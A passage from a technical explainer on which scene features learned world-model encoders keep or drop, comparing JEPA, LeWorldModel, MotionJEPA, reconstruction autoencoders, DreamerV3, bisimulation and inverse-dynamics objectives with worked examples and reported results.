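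The two terms of the loss explain it. Suppose the training data hold 1,000 clips, each filmed in front of different wallpaper, and the encoder outputs only a code for the wallpaper. The code never changes within a clip, so the prediction error is zero. The 1,000 codes differ from each other, so the embeddings are spread out and $R$ is small. The encoder therefore keeps both terms low without representing any objects. If the wallpaper instead changed randomly in every frame, its codes would spread the embeddings just as well, but the next code would be unpredictable, so the encoder would reach a lower loss by ignoring the wallpaper.

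The trap arises only when the background varies between clips and stays still within each one. Most ordinary video meets this condition, because each home or street looks different but doesn't move during filming. A simulator with the same white background in every recording avoids the trap, since the background cannot separate one embedding from another. This may be why LeWM did well on its original tasks.

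### A version that can be solved exactly

The wallpaper example shows what a bad encoder could get away with. To see which features win when several compete, Littwin, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features*, studied networks simple enough to solve on paper. The encoder is a product of $L$ matrices, the predictor is a single matrix, and neither has any nonlinearity. The features of the input vary independently of one another. For feature $i$, let $\kappa_i$ be the covariance between its value in the input (one frame, say) and in the target (the next frame), and let $\sigma_i^2$ be its variance in the input. The regression coefficient

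$$\rho_i = \kappa_i / \sigma_i^2$$

is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of the feature's next value from its present one. Finally, let $w_i$ be the distance that the embedding moves when feature $i$ changes by one unit. If training starts from small weights and stops gradients through the target, $w_i$ changes at the rate

$$\dot w_i = \kappa_i\, w_i^{\,3-1/L} - \frac{\kappa_i}{\rho_i}\, w_i^{\,3}.$$

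$w_i$ stops growing at $\rho_i^{L}$, where the two terms cancel. For a network trained to predict the target's pixels, the first exponent is $2 - 1/L$ and the final value is $\rho_i^{L/(L+1)}$.

With these final values, a one-unit difference in feature $i$ adds $w_i^2$ to the goal distance. In a five-layer network, a feature with $\rho = 0.9$ ends at $w = 0.59$ and one with $\rho = 0.5$ ends at $w = 0.031$, so the first counts more than 350 times as much as the second. In the network trained on pixels, it counts less than three times as much. A deep JEPA can therefore become almost invariant to a feature that is only moderately less predictable than another.

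Littwin and colleagues also worked out what $\rho$ means for video. If a feature is a pattern of strength $\lVert v\rVert$ whose brightness drifts over time, with correlation $\gamma$ from one frame to the next and added noise of variance $\eta^2$, then

$$\rho = \frac{\gamma\,\lVert v\rVert^2}{\eta^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2}.$$

A slow pattern has $\gamma$ near 1, so this agrees with what Sobal's team found. But noise also matters. A slow pattern of strength 1 with $\gamma = 0.99$ and noise of variance 1 has $\rho \approx 0.50$, while a faster pattern of the same strength with $\gamma = 0.95$ and noise of variance 0.25 has $\rho = 0.76$. The faster, cleaner pattern therefore dominates the embedding.

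Real encoders are nonlinear, and Littwin and colleagues say they have not checked how far their result applies to such encoders. The result also assumes that features vary independently, which excludes many of the most important cases.

### Choosing features as a set

Levy and colleagues drop the independence assumption. In their example, a cyclist is waiting at a traffic light. The light's next colour may be impossible to predict, so under an analysis that scores each feature on its own, the encoder should discard the light. But the light's present colour helps to predict whether the cyclist will ride or stop, so if the embedding includes the cyclist, leaving out the light makes the cyclist harder to predict.

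They therefore compare whole sets of features. Write $S$ for a set of features and $Y_t(S)$ for their joint values at time $t$. The entropy $H$ measures how uncertain something is, in bits, and the mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how many bits of uncertainty about $B$ disappear once $A$ is known. A set is *feasible* if some encoder can represent all of it and its entropy exactly fills the embedding. An ideally trained encoder then represents

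$$S^\star \in \underset{S\ \text{feasible}}{\arg\max}\; I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big),$$

the feasible set whose present values carry the most information about its own next values. They call this set the *predictive closure*. The proof goes as follows.

1. Assume that the term against collapse gives every encoder's embeddings $Z_t$ the same distribution. Their entropy, $H(Z_{t+1})$, is then the same for all encoders.
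2. By definition, $I(Z_t;Z_{t+1}) = H(Z_{t+1}) - H(Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t)$. Only the last term differs between encoders.
3. Assume that the prediction errors are Gaussian, with the same variance $u$ in each of the $k$ coordinates. The lowest reachable prediction loss is $ku$, and $H(Z_{t+1}\mid Z_t)$ equals $\tfrac{k}{2}\log(2\pi e u)$ plus a constant. Both rise with $u$, so the encoder with the lowest loss also has the greatest mutual information.
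4. Knowing every feature that can be read from an embedding amounts to knowing the embedding, so $Y_t(S)$ can replace $Z_t$.

If the errors are not Gaussian, reducing the loss still raises a lower bound on the mutual information. The theorem also requires an embedding too small to hold all the information in the image.

Maximising this information is the same as minimising a sum of two costs:

$$\underbrace{H\big(Y_{t+1}(S)\mid o_t\big)}_{\text{aleatoric uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I\big(o_t;\,Y_{t+1}(S)\mid Y_t(S)\big)}_{\text{predictive leakage}}.$$

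*Aleatoric uncertainty* is what remains unknown about the set's next values given the whole current picture. *Predictive leakage* is the information in the picture that would help predict those values but is missing from the embedding. Keeping wallpaper that never changes adds to neither, while keeping random flicker adds to aleatoric uncertainty. Keeping the traffic light also adds to aleatoric uncertainty, because its next colour is uncertain, but it reduces predictive leakage if the embedding includes the cyclist, whose next movements the light helps predict.

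### Testing the traffic light

To test this, Levy and colleagues built videos in which each frame shows two small photographs and a tiny red or green light. At each step, a new photograph replaces one of the two. With probability $q$, the light's colour determines which one is replaced; otherwise the choice is random. The light's next colour is always random, with red and green equally likely. The encoder outputs only three numbers, so encoding one feature leaves less capacity for others.

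According to the theory, if an embedding held both photographs completely, the light would take up one bit of capacity at every $q$. It would add nothing to the set's predictive information at $q = 0$, about 0.19 bits at $q = 0.5$ and a full bit at $q = 1$. In the experiment, probes decoded the light from the frozen embedding more accurately as $q$ rose, although the light stayed just as unpredictable. Heavier regularisation weakened this effect but did not remove it.

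Their other experiments show features losing their place for reasons that have nothing to do with the features themselves. In one, a frame holds two pairs of photographs, and the members of each pair tend to copy each other from frame to frame. Making the copying more reliable in one pair improved the embedding's record of that pair and degraded its record of the other, whose behaviour had not changed. In another, they enlarged a group of mutually predictive photographs from 2 to 16. The group became steadily harder to read, and at 16 the smaller, less predictable pair beat it in all three training runs. (With a lighter regulariser, only one run in three showed this reversal.)

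If these effects carry over to larger systems, whether an encoder keeps information about the cup would depend on both the cup and what else appeared in the training videos. A ticking clock on the kitchen wall, for example, could cause the encoder to leave out something else.

When Levy and colleagues added a loss for reconstructing a coarse version of one photograph, its partner became almost as easy to decode, even though the loss did not include the partner. Giving the photograph to the predictor as an extra input also made the partner easier to decode at most settings, but had mixed effects on the other pair. Since a robot's action is an extra input too, they suggest that encoders trained with actions will tend to keep what the agent can affect, though they did not test this with real actions.

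These results all come from toy videos and a three-dimensional embedding. They support the direction of each predicted effect, but Levy and colleagues leave measuring its size in large models to future work.

### What LeWorldModel keeps of Pong

In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a full-sized LeWM on three simple games they wrote. In Pong, an agent moves two bats to hit a ball, and a scoreboard changes only when someone scores. In Golf, the agent steers a ball past moving obstacles on a wooden background. The researchers trained each encoder on 10 million four-frame episodes, then trained probes to recover every scene factor from its 192-number embedding. They report the probes' error on a scale where 0 is perfect recovery and 1 is no better than always guessing the average, so a lower error means the encoder kept more information.

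| Scene factor | Untrained encoder | LeWM, default settings | LeWM, tuned | MotionJEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: score | 0.115 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Pong: bats | 0.093 | 1.002 | 0.018 | 0.003 |
| Pong: ball | 0.143 | 0.999 | 0.163 | 0.005 |
| Golf: wooden background | 0.653 | 0.084 | 0.110 | 0.033 |
| Golf: ball | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.909 | 0.033 |
| Golf: moving bars | 0.857 | 1.002 | 1.001 | 0.095 |

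In Pong, LeWM with default settings preserves the score almost perfectly but loses the ball and both bats. An illustration at the front of *MotionJEPA* shows this type of encoder preserving the bats too, but the probe errors for the default settings rule that out. Tuned with the best of ten weights for the anti-collapse term, LeWM does preserve the bats and most of the information about the ball. That weight was more than a thousand times the default. In Golf, none of the weights tried preserved the ball or the bars.

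The untrained column shows that a probe can find Pong's ball with an error of 0.143 even when the encoder's weights are random, so training removed information about the ball that was there at the start. Karmann and colleagues observed the same effect during training in their third game, in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti. LeWM's error on the dinosaur's position fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps, then climbed back to 1.0 by step 20,000, with no sign of the problem in the training loss.

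Predictive closure explains some of this. Levy and colleagues cite the Pong result as support, since a score that rarely changes is very easy to predict. Other parts fit less well. The positions in Pong and the score come to six values, which should fit easily into 192 numbers, so lack of room doesn't obviously explain the loss. The bell curve may be the cause, because two scores from 0 to 99 give 10,000 combinations, and an encoder could satisfy SIGReg by scattering those across the whole space while encoding little else. The bats also count against the suggestion that actions protect what the agent controls, since the default encoder lost them even though LeWM's predictor received their velocities as its actions.

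MotionJEPA, their remedy, adds a second encoder for the *difference image*, which is one frame subtracted from the next. A small network must predict the embedding of that image from the two frames' ordinary embeddings, which it can do only if those embeddings record what moved. With this addition, every error in the table falls below 0.1.

The loss of moving objects also shows up in planning. Karmann and colleagues added a wood-grain background to LeWM's four original tasks, using a different crop for each recording and keeping it fixed throughout. LeWM reached the goal in 20.4% of trials on average, and MotionJEPA in 81.8%. In the block-pushing task, LeWM succeeded in 4% of trials. Karmann and colleagues chose the distractor and had an interest in promoting their own method, but a textured surface that differs between recordings is not unusual.

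### Which scene factors the goal distance would penalise

For LeWM-sized encoders, the evidence points fairly consistently towards a goal distance dominated by whatever stays fixed. How far this extends to V-JEPA 2 is uncertain. Its embedding has nearly 2,000 times as many numbers as LeWM's, and it is trained to fill in hidden parts of a clip, where the wallpaper code alone would not give a low loss at every position. Probes on V-JEPA 2 also classify 77.3% of clips correctly in Something-Something v2, a test of recognising hand movements with objects, and an encoder that had discarded motion would be very unlikely to score that high.

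In the kitchen, the tiles, the furniture and the pictures on the fridge all persist, and so does the cup as long as nobody touches it. If the goal photograph comes from the same kitchen on the same day, the tiles and furniture match and don't affect the planning. If someone moves a chair or lays a new tablecloth between the photograph and the task, these things become unwanted constraints, and the planner would compare plans partly by how well they hide the tablecloth. The embedding has two reasons to include the lamp's state, since the lamp stays on or off for whole clips and also helps predict how bright everything else will be. The cup's position competes with all of this for space in the embedding. What counts as persistent also depends on the time between training frames, because a cup that stands still for a quarter of a second may well have moved after ten minutes.

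The encoder would mostly leave out steam from the kettle and leaves outside the window, as expected from the argument about grass. It could keep a pilot light that comes on unpredictably if the videos also show what the light heats. An alarm light that is just as unpredictable would mostly be left out if nobody in the videos ever responds to it. Ayan Pendharkar found this pattern in a 2026 experiment with a visual cue that determined which action earned a reward.

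This forecast is limited in two ways. Predictive closure determines which features an embedding contains, but not how the encoder spaces them. Also, all of the selection experiments here except the deep linear analysis relied on probes, which don't measure how much a feature counts in the goal distance. Still, if probes can't find a scene factor at all, the goal image almost certainly doesn't constrain it.

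## Encoders trained to redraw the picture

LeWorldModel's embedding could leave out the ball in Pong because nothing in training required including it. Training by reconstruction penalizes such omissions. A second network, the *decoder*, has to redraw the picture from the embedding alone, so whatever the embedding leaves out causes an error in the drawing.

Training an encoder to redraw its input has advantages for someone who sets goals with photographs. The designer needs no list of edits, so nobody decides in advance that colour doesn't matter. Training also drops nothing on purpose. An alarm light that nobody in the videos responds to still adds to the error if the drawing gets it wrong. People can also check a goal by decoding its embedding. If the decoded kitchen is missing its cup, they learn before the robot moves that the goal doesn't include the cup. A cup in the decoded image is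 weaker evidence that the goal does include it, because the decoder may draw one by default if most of its training pictures had a cup on that shelf.

### Autoencoders, masked autoencoders and Dreamer

An *autoencoder* is the plain version of the idea. With encoder $f$ and decoder $g$, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(o)) - o\rVert^2,$$

and the embedding usually holds fewer numbers than the picture, so the encoder can't simply copy it.

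A *masked autoencoder* hides some patches, gives the encoder the others, and trains the decoder to fill in the missing pixels. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) reports that masking raises ImageNet accuracy from about 50% to 74%. But masking also makes it less certain that the encoder keeps everything in the image. Suppose a ball fits inside one patch and nothing else in the scene depends on it. If that patch is hidden, the encoder gets no information about the ball. If the patch is visible, recording the ball doesn't help the decoder fill in the other patches, so it doesn't lower the loss. A cup that spans two patches is more likely to be recorded, because one half helps the decoder predict the other.

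The best-known world models trained by reconstruction are the Dreamer family. Dreamer learns from rewards and uses no goal picture, but its training still has to settle what the encoder keeps. In the third version, DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) describe in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the encoder turns each image $o_t$ into discrete codes $z_t$, and a recurrent network carries a memory $h_t$ of earlier codes and actions. From the combined state $s_t = (h_t, z_t)$ the model redraws the image and predicts the reward $r_t$ and whether the episode continues, $c_t$. The loss for one step is

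$$-\ln p(o_t|s_t) - \ln p(r_t|s_t) - \ln p(c_t|s_t) + \max(1, K_{\text{dyn}}) + 0.1\max(1, K_{\text{rep}}).$$

$K_{\text{dyn}}$ and $K_{\text{rep}}$ have the same value, the amount of information that the image adds to the codes beyond what the memory predicted. Training on $K_{\text{dyn}}$ improves the prediction, while training on $K_{\text{rep}}$ makes the codes easier to predict. Neither term penalizes the first nat of information (about 1.44 bits). A still background should therefore add little to the loss after the first frame, while a moving one adds to it at every step.

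On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues stopped either the reward and value predictions or the reconstruction from shaping the latent, and found that Dreamer's performance depended mainly on reconstruction. This is good evidence for the approach, because DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with a single configuration, and every agent they trained on Minecraft found a diamond within 100 million steps. *Dreamer-CDP*, which proposes a version without a decoder, reports that earlier decoder-free alternatives did worse than reconstruction on Crafter, a survival game.

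### How pixel error shares out capacity

In practice, embeddings carry less information than the picture, and the squared pixel error determines which features they lose. If $f$ and $g$ are both linear, the best embedding of $k$ numbers records where a picture lies along the $k$ directions in which the training pictures vary most. These numbers are the picture's first $k$ principal components, and the autoencoder loses variation in every other direction.

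Information theory gives a finer version, in bits. Suppose a picture consists of independent Gaussian components, component $i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$, and the total squared error must stay within a budget. The shortest code that meets the budget spends

$$R_i = \max\!\big(0,\ \tfrac12\log_2(\sigma_i^2/\theta)\big)$$

bits on component $i$, where the budget fixes the level $\theta$. This rule is called *reverse water-filling*. A component whose variance exceeds $\theta$ ends up with an error of $\theta$. A component whose variance is below $\theta$ gets no bits, and the decoder draws its average value every time. With invented variances for three features of the kitchen, the bits come out like this:

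| Feature | Variance | Bits at θ = 1 | Bits at θ = 0.5 | Bits at θ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 16 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Tablecloth | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Cup | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The encoder assigns no bits to the cup until it has assigned a total of 4 bits to the lighting and the tablecloth. If the lighting had a variance of 64, that total would be 5 bits, even though the cup hasn't changed.

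A small moving object can do worse than this, because its movement doesn't correspond to a single component. Take a greyscale image of 64 × 64 pixels whose overall brightness varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. A ball of 4 × 4 pixels, one unit brighter than its surroundings, is equally likely to be in any of 256 non-overlapping squares. Brightness has a variance of 4,096 × 0.01 = 40.96, all in one direction. The ball's total variance is about 16, but it spreads evenly over 255 directions with 0.0625 in each. A linear autoencoder would spend one number on brightness and then record every other feature with a variance above 0.0625 before it reached the ball. (A nonlinear encoder could store the ball's position in two numbers, so the linear case exaggerates the problem.)

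### A slightly brighter room and a misplaced ball

Even if the embedding is large enough to hold both brightness and ball, the goal distance still has to weigh one against the other. Brightening all 4,096 pixels by 0.1 adds 40.96 to the squared pixel distance. Moving the ball to a new place that doesn't overlap the old one adds only 32, because it changes 16 pixels by 1 where the ball was and another 16 where it is now. An embedding that preserves pixel distance therefore penalises a slightly brighter room more than a misplaced ball. The two penalties are equal at a brightening of about 0.09. The ball's contribution stops growing once it is four pixels out of place, so the distance is the same whether the ball is 5 pixels from its goal or 50.

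Real encoders need not preserve pixel distance, and reconstruction training doesn't determine whether they do. *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) solves the linear case exactly. Multiplying the best reconstruction embedding by any invertible matrix leaves the error unchanged, because the decoder can undo the multiplication. An encoder could therefore shrink the brightness coordinate to a hundredth of its size, and the decoder could redraw the picture just as well. So a small reconstruction error shows that a feature is somewhere in the embedding, but gives very little information about how much the feature affects the goal distance.

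Their solution for *joint embedding*, the family of methods that includes DINO, is unique up to a rotation, which does not change distances. It also gives every feature it keeps the same spread, so a typical change in lighting would add as much to the distance from the goal as a typical change in the cup's position, if the embedding kept both.

### When matching embeddings beats redrawing

Balestriero and LeCun found that the directions with the most pixel variance can be less useful for classifying pictures than those with little variance. They projected the photographs in TinyImagenet onto the directions that explain 90% of the pixel variance, and a network trained on the results reached 45% accuracy. When they kept only the low-variance directions, which account for 20% of the variance, accuracy rose to 55%. This conflict between pixel variance and usefulness for classification mostly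 went away on pictures without backgrounds. They also found that autoencoders learn the high-variance directions first and the more useful ones much later in training.

Littwin and colleagues found a similar order in their deep linear networks. The time a pixel-trained network takes to learn a feature is, to a first approximation, inversely proportional to the feature's covariance with the target, and the feature's noise hardly matters. When they gave the features with the highest covariance the lowest predictability, a JEPA learned the most predictable features first, while the pixel-trained network first learned those with the highest covariance.

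These results leave open when reconstruction is the better choice. Van Assel and colleagues answer that for linear encoders, and their answer reduces to a comparison of two scores. Let $v$ be a feature's variance across pictures and $e$ the variance that the training edits add to it. With room for $k$ features and unlimited data, each method keeps the $k$ features with the highest scores:

$$\text{reconstruction: } \frac{v}{\sqrt{v+e}}, \qquad\qquad \text{joint embedding: } \frac{v}{v+e}.$$

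The reconstruction score grows with the size of the feature, while the joint-embedding score depends only on the ratio of $e$ to $v$. Under the joint-embedding score, a large feature therefore has no advantage over a small one if the edits disturb both in proportion to their size.

Suppose an encoder has room for one feature, and the designer wants it to keep the cup and ignore the lighting. The cup has a variance of 1, to which the edits add 0.25, so it scores 0.89 under reconstruction and 0.80 under joint embedding. If the lighting has a variance of 10, reconstruction keeps it instead of the cup unless the lighting edits have a variance above 115, while joint embedding needs only a variance above 2.5. If the lighting has a variance of 0.5, reconstruction drops it without any lighting edits, but joint embedding still needs edits with a variance above 0.125, because a feature that no edit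 touches gets the maximum score of 1. The two methods need the same lighting edits when the lighting and the cup have equal variance.

Reconstruction is the safer method when the unwanted features are small in pixels and nobody knows which edits to use. Joint embedding depends much less on choosing the right edits when the unwanted features are large, which Van Assel and colleagues consider more typical of real images. That seems right for a room seen by a fixed camera, where the walls and the light cover far more pixels than the cup.

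They then tested whether real networks follow the same pattern, using 100 classes of ImageNet and increasingly severe pixelation, noise and zoom blur. From the mildest level to the worst, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell by an average of 25.1% on a masked autoencoder's embeddings and by 10.5% on DINO's. Under pixelation, accuracy fell from 64.9% to 46.8% for the masked autoencoder and from 68.7% to 60.2% for DINO. This agrees with the theory, though DINO's training edits include blur, which may have prepared it for the zoom blur.

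### Small objects in reward-trained agents

*R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) makes the capacity argument against DreamerV3 and tests it more directly. It replaces DreamerV3's decoder with a loss that makes each number in a projection of the latent state correlate with the matching number in the image's embedding and with no other. It also introduces DMC-Subtle, a set of simulated control tasks with shrunken objects. In one task, an arm has to reach a target a third of its usual size. If that refers to width, the target covers a ninth as many pixels as usual, and its share of the pixel error shrinks proportionally.

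Their agent was competitive with DreamerV3 on the standard tasks, trained 1.59 times faster, and did substantially better on DMC-Subtle. But they built it on a separate reimplementation and compared it with the official DreamerV3 program, so some of the difference could come from the code. Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) also dropped the decoder in *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, and report matching or exceeding DreamerV3 on the standard control tasks. Dreamer's success with reconstruction therefore no longer shows that control needs it.

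*Small Features Matter* (Ikram, Christ and colleagues, 2025) gives the same diagnosis but keeps the pixel loss. It adds a loss for predicting future embeddings to DreamerV3 and reports significant improvements on a set of Atari games and on control tasks with visual distractions. This suggests that the two kinds of training can share one latent.

All of these agents also learn from rewards, and a reward for reaching the target helps the encoder find it. A planner that has only a goal image has no reward to help its encoder.

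### Robot control from reconstructed and semantic embeddings

*Reconstruction or Semantics?* (Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of the two approaches in a planner. Using about 60,000 recordings of a real robot arm, the team trained one world model for each of several frozen encoders, keeping the predictor's main design, the data and the training schedule the same. Three encoders, VAE (from Stable Diffusion 3), VA-VAE and Cosmos, came from image and video generators and had learned to redraw pictures. Three others, which the team calls *semantic* encoders, had learned other tasks: V-JEPA 2.1, Web-DINO (which follows DINOv2) and SigLIP 2, which learned to match pictures with text. The team also tested each semantic encoder with its output compressed to 96 numbers per position.

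In the planning test, the goal was the embedding of the frame the robot actually reached one or four steps later. The researchers compared the actions the cross-entropy method found with those the robot had taken. In another test, a pretrained robot policy acted inside each world model, and two vision-language models judged from the generated video whether the policy had succeeded.

| Encoder | Numbers per position | Action error, 1 step | Action error, 4 steps | Judged success |
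|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 16 | 0.111 | 0.612 | 16.9% |
| VA-VAE | 32 | 0.097 | 0.543 | 17.5% |
| Cosmos | 16 | 0.112 | 0.661 | 24.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 1,024 | 0.084 | 0.424 | 34.4% |
| Web-DINO | 1,024 | 0.090 | 0.474 | 21.2% |
| SigLIP 2 | 1,152 | 0.082 | 0.523 | 32.5% |
| V-JEPA 2.1, compressed | 96 | 0.089 | 0.548 | 36.2% |
| Web-DINO, compressed | 96 | 0.090 | 0.531 | 30.0% |
| SigLIP 2, compressed | 96 | 0.086 | 0.537 | 33.1% |

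The semantic encoders have lower action errors, so their goal distances point more reliably to the right movement. But some of that advantage seems to come from size. After compression, their four-step errors are about the same as VA-VAE's, and only the smaller one-step advantage remains. The compressor is an autoencoder trained to reconstruct the encoder's features, so a version of the capacity argument applies to it too. It first discards features that vary little in the semantic embedding, and Nilaksh and colleagues suspect that these include precise action information.

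The success rates deserve less weight because they come from 160 trials per encoder, and a world model that predicts success too readily could inflate them. Uncompressed Web-DINO also has a lower success rate than Cosmos. In the videos, world models built on reconstruction encoders tended to get objects wrong, such as a basket or a towel, while those built on semantic encoders tended to get the geometry wrong, with one showing a drawer that opened too little.

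Neither test covers the brighter room. In the planning test, the goal frame comes from a moment later in the same recording, so the light and the background hardly change.

### Larger embeddings and other losses

Defenders of reconstruction can reply that the capacity argument applies to small embeddings and raw pixel error, and that both can change. More capacity lowers $\theta$ in the water-filling rule until some bits go to the cup. Balestriero and LeCun accept this, and say that a large enough autoencoder will include the features useful for perception, though it may need long training.

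When Nilaksh and colleagues used a larger predictor, the VAE-based model overtook the semantic ones on several measures of picture quality and narrowed the gap in judged success. But its one-step action error was still higher than that of every semantic encoder. This fits the ball example, since a larger predictor can recover a missing feature but doesn't change the pixel distance, which stays at 40.96 for the brighter room and 32 for the ball.

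Changing the loss goes further. A *perceptual loss* compares pictures after passing them through a frozen pretrained network $\phi$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \phi(g(f(o))) - \phi(o)\rVert^2.$$

If $\phi$ responds weakly to brightness, errors in brightness add little to the loss, and the encoder uses more of its capacity for whatever $\phi$ responds to strongly. The people who trained $\phi$ therefore determine what the encoder keeps. With DINO as $\phi$, errors in colour would matter less to the extent that DINO ignores colour, and this would remove much of the case for reconstruction. There is little direct evidence from world models. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), a report on attempts to have AI systems do research, includes a proposal to replace Dreamer's pixel loss entirely with a perceptual one, but the project got no further than implementation.

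Designers can also train the encoder to keep what matters without giving up the pixel loss. Balestriero and LeCun added a classification loss to an autoencoder, and its accuracy on ten classes went from about 50% to almost 90% with no visible change in reconstruction error. Encoding the information people want can change pixel error very little, so a good-looking decoded picture is poor evidence about what a simple classifier can read from the embedding. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) reports that reconstructing only the task-relevant parts of the image was enough for robust performance when rewards were sparse, but somebody has to mark those parts first.

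The photographer can also use a cruder method, zooming in to give an object more weight. If the embedding roughly preserves pixel distance, an object's weight is about its area times the square of its contrast. Zooming in until the ball covers 8 × 8 pixels raises the squared distance for a misplaced ball from 32 to 128, well above the 40.96 for the brighter room. Likewise, a person who falls close to the camera would add a lot to the distance, while one who falls at the far end of the room might add less than the lamp.

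## Letting actions and rewards decide what to ignore

Pixel area, predictability and a list of image edits are all stand-ins for importance that don't depend on the robot's task. Another group of methods uses the agent's actions and rewards instead. Under these methods, two scenes should share an embedding when the difference between them doesn't affect what the agent can do or what reward it can get.

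Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, give the example of a divided freeway. An autoencoder produces a separate embedding for every arrangement of cars on the far side of the barrier, although none of those cars can reach the agent. They also note that the 2019 remake of the video game *Link's Awakening* kept similar gameplay, but the file grew from 8 MB to 5.8 GB, mostly because of how the game looks.

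Predicting embeddings instead of pixels removes some of that burden, but not the underlying problem. Kim (2026) points out in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* that two situations can lead to the same forecasts of what the camera will see and still require different actions, because rewards may not be visible.

### The bisimulation metric

A *reward* is a number that an agent receives at each step, and reinforcement learning adjusts the agent's behaviour to collect as much of it as possible. The *bisimulation metric* uses rewards to define how different two states are. Let $R(s,a)$ be the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, let $P(\cdot\,|\,s,a)$ be the probabilities of the next states, and let $c$ be a number between 0 and 1. Then

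$$d(s_i,s_j)=\max_a\Big[(1-c)\,\big|R(s_i,a)-R(s_j,a)\big|+c\,W_1\big(P(\cdot\,|\,s_i,a),\,P(\cdot\,|\,s_j,a);\,d\big)\Big].$$

$W_1$ is the least average distance, measured by $d$ itself, that probability must move to turn the first distribution into the second. If every action has a single outcome, $W_1$ is the value of $d$ between the two next states. The definition of $d$ is recursive, so two states are close when they give the same reward now and lead to states that are also close.

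Suppose a robot earns 1 for each step the cup is on the shelf and 0 for each step it is on the counter. The robot can either wait or put the cup on the shelf, and $c = 0.9$. If it waits, both states stay as they are, so the bracket equals $0.1 + 0.9d$. If it puts the cup on the shelf, both states end with the cup there, so the bracket equals 0.1. Waiting gives the larger value, so $d = 0.1 + 0.9d$, which gives $d = 1$.

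If two scenes differ only in whether the lamp is on, the distance $d$ between them is 0. Their rewards are equal, and every action leads to another pair that differs at most in the lamp, so $d$ can be no larger than $0.9d$ and must be 0. This holds even if the robot can work the switch. But if the robot needed light to find the cup, its attempt to put the cup up would fail in the dark, and the distance between the scenes would be positive without anyone having to specify that the lamp matters.

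### Deep Bisimulation for Control

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, trained an image encoder to reproduce such distances. Taking the maximum over all actions is impractical with images, so their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), compares states under the agent's current behaviour. It draws pairs of recorded steps and minimises

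$$\Big(\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert_1-|r_i-r_j|-\gamma\,W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot\,|\,\bar z_i,a_i),\,\hat P(\cdot\,|\,\bar z_j,a_j)\big)\Big)^2,$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards, $\hat P$ a learned model of the next embedding, and $W_2$ a relative of $W_1$ that is easy to compute for Gaussian distributions. The bars mean that training does not adjust the embeddings through that term. Training updates the agent's behaviour, the encoder and the dynamics model in turn.

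Such a distance limits how far apart the values of two states can be. If $c$ is at least as large as the discount, then $|V^*(s_i)-V^*(s_j)| \le d(s_i,s_j)/(1-c)$, where $V^*$ is the total discounted reward that the best behaviour collects. In the cup example with a discount of 0.9, the shelf state has a value of 10 and the counter state has a value of 9. The best behaviour puts the cup up at once, so the distance under that behaviour is 0.1, and the bound equals the true difference of 1.

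Zhang and colleagues tested DBC on simulated control tasks, such as making a body walk or run, with three kinds of background. A competing method that learns by reconstruction generally did best with plain backgrounds. When they added drifting coloured circles, the other methods got worse but DBC did not. DBC was well ahead when ordinary videos played behind the robot. In a photorealistic driving simulator, its car travelled 179 m on average, compared with 123 m for an agent trained directly on pixels and 107 m for DeepMDP, another method that learns a latent dynamics model. However, DBC crashed harder than DeepMDP, and the driving comparison is based on only three training runs.

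The background results are the strongest evidence in this section for reward-based invariance, but they concern agents that act on a reward. DBC used its dynamics model only to train the encoder, and Zhang and colleagues left planning with the model to future work.

### Recovering the action from what changed

Robot recordings often lack rewards but usually include actions. An *inverse dynamics* model takes the embeddings of two successive images and predicts which action came between them. Training the encoder to reduce this model's prediction error forces it to keep whatever the action changed.

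Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) build a JEPA on this idea in *Sensorimotor World Models*. With $h$ as the inverse model, they minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(f(o_t),a_t)-f(o_{t+1})\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(f(o_t),f(o_{t+1}))-a_t\rVert^2 .$$

Only the second term protects them against collapse. With a constant encoder, the inverse model could only predict the average action, so more accurate predictions require embeddings that vary.

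The tests used tiny worlds of coloured dots. With one dot that the action moves, the 64-number embedding used essentially two directions, and a square grid of dot positions became a nearly square grid in the embedding. With a second dot that moved at random, the number of sizeable directions still matched what the agent could control. These results are more directly relevant to the goal distance than a probe's would be.

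A single-step inverse model can still merge scenes that a goal image needs to keep apart. Suppose a robot moves one square left or right along a corridor, and its encoder records only the remainder when the square's number is divided by 3. One step right raises that remainder by 1 (with 2 going back to 0) and one step left lowers it, so the inverse model can always identify the action. But squares 1, 4 and 7 share an embedding, so a robot at square 1 would already satisfy a goal photograph taken at square 7. Away from the ends of the corridor, the forward prediction error is zero too. The loss therefore did not guarantee the well-ordered grid that Ivashkov and colleagues found in their networks.

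Lamb and colleagues' method, AC-State, widens the gap between the two images. It minimises

$$-\log P\big(a_t \mid f(o_t),\,f(o_{t+k});\,k\big)$$

for gaps $k$ drawn at random up to a limit $K$, so the model must guess the *first* action on the way to a later image. In the corridor, three steps right from square 4 end at 7 and three steps left end at 1. An encoder that merges 1 and 7 can't say which way the robot set off, and its loss rises.

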